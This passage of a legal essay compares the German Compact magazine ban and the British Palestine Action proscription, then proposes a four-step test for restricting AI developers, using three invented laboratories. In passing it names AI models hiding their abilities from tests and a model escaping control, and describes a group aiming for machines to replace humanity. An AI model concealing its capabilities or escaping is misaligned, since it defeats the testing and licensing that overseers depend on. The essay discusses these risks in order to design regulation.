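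A minister may ban an association even if it is unable to achieve its aims. The judges confirmed that the potentiality requirement protects only political parties, and that the state need not wait for a concrete danger. The state must, however, show that the association has a combative attitude, meaning that it intends to put its unconstitutional ideas into practice. In the judges' view, Compact had such an attitude because it organised campaigns and rallies and put up a stage for the AfD's election tour.

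The ban failed on proportionality. Article 9(2) requires a minister to ban an organisation that meets its conditions, so the judges considered proportionality as part of those conditions. They asked whether the unconstitutional aims shaped the organisation as a whole, and decided that they did not yet. Most of the quotations in the ministry's file could be read as harsh but lawful criticism of immigration policy, and much of the magazine dealt with other subjects, such as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The judges also counted it in Elsässer's favour that he had started out on the political left and followed whatever topics seemed likely to sell.

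The judges therefore never had to decide whether something milder would have worked. They had raised the question in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Vereinsrechtliches Verbot eines Medienunternehmens* (2024), which suspended the ban and mentioned milder measures such as bans on particular events. Verfassungsblog's *Ist das Presse oder kann das weg?* (2025) argues that the court could probably have upheld the ban if it had built freedom of the press into association law more consistently. Either way, the shaping requirement favours organisations that do many things, so a company with one extreme aim and a dozen ordinary products is harder to ban than a small group with only that aim.

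### Palestine Action

The British case depended much more on what the organisation had done. Palestine Action, which Huda Ammori co-founded in 2020, tried to shut down the British business of the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems by raiding its factories and attacking firms that worked with it. On 20 June 2025 activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military aircraft. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, decided the same day to ban the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July. Officials had been preparing the ban since March.

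In February, three High Court judges found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful in *Huda Ammori -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). According to the Inner Temple Library's *High Court* (2026), they did so because Cooper had gone against her own policy by counting the extra criminal offences that a ban brings as an advantage, and because the ban interfered disproportionately with free expression and assembly. Brussels Signal's *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action terror ban as prosecutions resume* (2026) reports that only a handful of the group's hundreds of activities had counted as terrorism.

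Five appeal judges reversed this in June. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) describes the evidence they relied on. An "Underground Manual" advised members to work in small cells, avoid detection and disrupt targets "without restraint", and explained how to smash things with a sledgehammer. The group was responsible for three raids that met the legal definition of terrorism because of the damage they caused. Ammori's side had said surprisingly little about the group's membership and organisation, and the judges took this as deliberate secrecy. They concluded that the group meant to close down a lawful business by intimidation.

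They then applied a four-question proportionality test. They agreed that protecting national security and other people's rights was important enough to justify limiting free speech, and that a ban would help by disrupting the group's recruitment and funding. They could not identify a less intrusive measure that would have done the same. When they weighed the ban's harms against its benefits, they accepted that people might now be afraid to speak up for Palestinians at all, but gave more weight to the experts' view that the attacks were becoming more serious. They criticised the High Court for finding that the group's activities had not "yet" reached the necessary level, and thought the home secretary was better placed than a court to judge future danger.

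The finding on milder measures is open to question, because prosecutors have successfully used ordinary criminal law. On 3 December a jury convicted eight activists of criminal damage and burglary over one of the three raids, at a factory in Kent, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026). Four others went to prison in June over a raid near Bristol, in which one of them fractured a police officer's spine with a sledgehammer. But the Kent raid took place in June 2024, two and a half years before the verdict, and a group can do a great deal of damage in that time.

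The home secretary's advisers may also have underestimated how many arrests the ban would lead to. Arab News' *Palestine Action ban drives surge in UK terror-related arrests* (2026) reports 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, of which 3,630 were for supporting the group, often by holding a sign. That is about eleven times the yearly average between 1974 and 1995, when the IRA was bombing English cities.

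The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November and had not ruled by 3 December, so the ban remains in force. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), the main figure her lawyers cited was that officials assessed only three of 385 actions over five years as terrorism. Much of the argument concerned whether the attack on the officer could be attributed to the group. Her side said that nobody else on the Bristol raid had intended or expected it. Lord Reed, the court's president, replied that such things are liable to happen if people go in with sledgehammers, as the group encouraged them to do. Lord Stephens asked whether the group had condemned the attack, and her lawyer admitted that it had not, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action refuses to apologise for sledgehammer attack against policewoman*.

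Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, objects that an already broad law now comes with broad powers for ministers. UA.News' *UN committee warns against misuse of laws amid UK case* reports that in November the UN Human Rights Committee criticised vague laws against "extremist" or "undesirable" organisations. A future law against "anti-human" AI companies would be open to the same criticism.

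### A full test

Neither law is a complete test for an AI developer. German association law allows a ban even if the group could never achieve its aims, and under British law a group's aims are grounds for a ban only if terrorism is also involved. A better test would combine four steps.

Officials would first identify the organisation's real aim and ask whether achieving it would destroy something that the state may protect. They would then show that the organisation holds this aim, by tracing the aim to the organisation's charter, its leaders or outsiders whose views it has adopted. Next, they would show that the organisation has the capacity to achieve the aim, which German judges require before banning a party. Banning an organisation that lacks this capacity restricts people who are no danger to what the ban protects, and ordinary criminal law can deal with any crimes they commit.

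The last step is proportionality. The Court of Appeal took its four questions from a case about a company. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because it feared the bank's services were helping Iran's nuclear programme. In 2013 a majority of the Supreme Court ruled the order unlawful, largely because any Iranian bank posed the same danger and the government had not justified singling out one of them. An AI developer could make the same argument if a restriction applied to it but not to its equally capable rivals.

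The available measures, from mildest to harshest, are a duty to disclose facts, an outside audit, a licence, a limit on computing power, suspension and dissolution. Officials should choose the mildest one that would work, and they have to show that they considered the others. Judge Lin found that the Department of War had failed to do this with Anthropic. Three invented developers show what results the test might give.

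### A tiny group that wants AI to replace humanity

The group has eight members. Its charter says that machines should take over from humans, whether or not people agree, and that the group will build a system to do it. It owns 16 H100 chips.

The aim is clearly harmful. In the Compact case, the German judges based human dignity on membership of the human species alone, and held that nobody may be unconditionally subordinated to a collective or an ideology. Handing power to a machine against people's will would also end democracy. A charter that expected people to choose their successors freely, as Daniel Faggella does, would be a much harder case. Attribution is simple because all eight members signed the charter.

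The group lacks the required capacity, because its chips would need about 200 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The real danger is that it might download a published model and fine-tune it to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which many people without a charter could also do.

A disclosure duty is therefore enough for now. An audit of 16 chips would reveal little, and a ban would not stop eight people from downloading a model. But people who want humanity replaced may not report honestly, so cloud companies should also have to report any customer who rents a large amount of computing power. If the members start to prepare an attack, the police can arrest them.

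German law could allow a ban on an AI company whose charter aims to replace humanity. The interior minister would have to show that the group was acting on its charter, for example by raising money and training models, but not that it had any chance of success. The ban on Compact magazine was overturned because its unconstitutional aims did not shape the organisation as a whole. That argument would not help this group, since replacing humanity is all it does. In Britain the minister could not ban the group unless it also threatened or planned terrorism, and in the United States the charter would be protected speech.

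The result changes if a billionaire gives the group $5 billion. Better safeguards would not help, because the harm would come from the group achieving its aim. An audit would only confirm the plan, so the mildest adequate measure would be a licensing system that denied the group permission for any large training run. Its members would still be free to publish, recruit and use ordinary chatbots. If they trained a large model anyway, officials could suspend the group's operations and take custody of the model's weights.

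### A rich laboratory that says it will build superintelligence safely

The laboratory has 3,000 employees, a popular chatbot and computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at a realistic speed. Its charter and its chief executive say that it will build superintelligence and keep it under control.

The AI developer that most people worried about superintelligence have in mind easily passes the tests of attribution and capacity, but its aim is lawful. A German court would not treat a promise to build a controllable system that cures diseases as an attack on human dignity, and would take into account that the company mostly sells a chatbot. British terrorism law does not apply either. A US court could dissolve the company only if it had broken the law or abused its charter. The laws on banned organisations therefore do not cover this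 developer, and any restriction has to come from a regulatory law like those for medicines and reactors.

Disclosure would not be enough, because the laboratory could define its own milestones, as OpenAI did with its "research intern" goal. Outside auditors could check the facts but could not stop a dangerous run. A licence is the mildest measure that could do so, provided the authority must give approval before each large run and before each use of a new model to improve later ones, and is able to refuse it.

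A limit on computing power would do more damage, since it would also stop the training of useful models. The limit becomes necessary if the authority cannot trust its tests because models can hide their abilities, as GPT-6 Astra can. As a compromise, the licence could allow each training run to be only slightly larger than the last, so that a testing mistake is less likely to be catastrophic.

Suspension is a reasonable response to a specific event, such as a breach of the licence or a model that escapes. Dissolution is the worst fit. When an American company dissolves, it normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and the most valuable asset might be the weights of the dangerous model. Under German law, the state could confiscate the weights and become the model's owner. A law that dissolved an AI company would need separate rules about who, if anyone, keeps the weights.

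### An equally capable laboratory that declares nothing

This laboratory has the same number of chips, and its website says that it develops useful software. Officials cannot identify a harmful aim from that statement. They could look for the laboratory's real aim in internal plans, job advertisements and pay offers, as German judges look beyond a party's programme.

Anyone applying this law to an AI company should be careful about treating secrecy alone as evidence. The judges in the Palestine Action case counted secrecy against the group, but it had a manual on avoiding detection and its members were breaking into factories. Businesses have ordinary reasons to keep plans from competitors. A refusal to give inspectors information that the law requires would be much stronger evidence.

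The licence is again the mildest measure that would work, because it depends on the size of the training run and the model's abilities. The Bank Mellat ruling suggests that a British court might reject a licence requirement aimed only at the laboratory that had been open about its goal. The authority would need the power to demand the silent laboratory's plans, since it would have no public statements to help it decide when to inspect.

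Giving a false answer in a licence application would be conduct, and could justify suspension whatever the laboratory's aims were. Persistent fraud is one of the few grounds on which New York already allows dissolution, and it would be the strongest case for dissolving an AI company, whether or not the company aimed to build superintelligence.

The table shows how each measure would work for the three developers. The mildest adequate one is in bold.

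| Measure | Tiny group | Laboratory that declares superintelligence | Laboratory that declares nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | **Enough for now, if cloud companies report too** | Laboratory can choose flattering definitions | Reveals little unless officials can demand plans |
| Audit | Almost nothing to inspect | Finds dangers but cannot stop a run | Finds dangers but cannot stop a run |
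| Licence | Needed if the group becomes rich; officials would refuse it | **Can stop or limit a run in advance** | **Can stop or limit a run in advance** |
| Computing limit | Group is far below any likely limit | Needed if tests are unreliable | Needed if tests are unreliable |
| Suspension | If it trains a large model without permission | After an escape or a breach of the licence | After an escape, a breach or a false application |
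| Dissolution | Possible in Germany, but members keep their skills | Might put the weights up for sale | Only for persistent fraud or evasion |

### Votes and products

A court that considers banning a party has a fairly clear idea of how the harm would happen. The party would win votes, take office and carry out its programme. In the Compact case, the judges similarly considered what Elsässer's circle would do if it could help to govern the country. An AI laboratory usually has no programme for governing. It aims to make a product, and scientists disagree about what that product would do. Interpreting a laboratory's charter, as judges interpret a party's speeches, would not tell them whether a superintelligence can be controlled.

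A party's aims also tend to be its own, so if a court bans a party that plans to abolish elections, its rivals don't take up the plan. Several AI companies share the aim of building superintelligence, so dissolving one would probably move its engineers and customers to the others. A rule for all laboratories therefore works better than a ban on one, whereas a ban on all parties would make no sense.

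It is also harder to judge when to act against an AI company than against a party. A party's progress towards power is visible in polls and election results, and German judges could count the NPD's council seats when deciding whether to ban it. Outsiders can't see how close a laboratory is to power unless it tells them or inspectors check. Disclosure and audits are therefore more useful for companies than for parties, even where they are not enough.

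Restricting a company should in one respect be easier than banning a political party. A party ban takes a choice away from voters, while customers who lose a chatbot can normally switch to another. Baraník notes that the European Court of Human Rights reserves party bans for the most serious cases. The court has been less demanding about dissolving other associations. In *Vona v. Hungary* (2013) it upheld the dissolution of an association linked to a paramilitary movement that marched through Roma villages, and said that only party bans require the strictest scrutiny.

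The comparison with parties works best for a developer whose aim is political. If a company's leaders said their system should rule in place of elected governments, and were building it for that purpose, nobody would need to settle whether superintelligence is controllable before calling the aim unconstitutional. A German minister could use section 17 against the company. Its lawyers would probably answer that it also sold translation software to millions of people, and that the plan to replace parliament did not shape the business as a whole.
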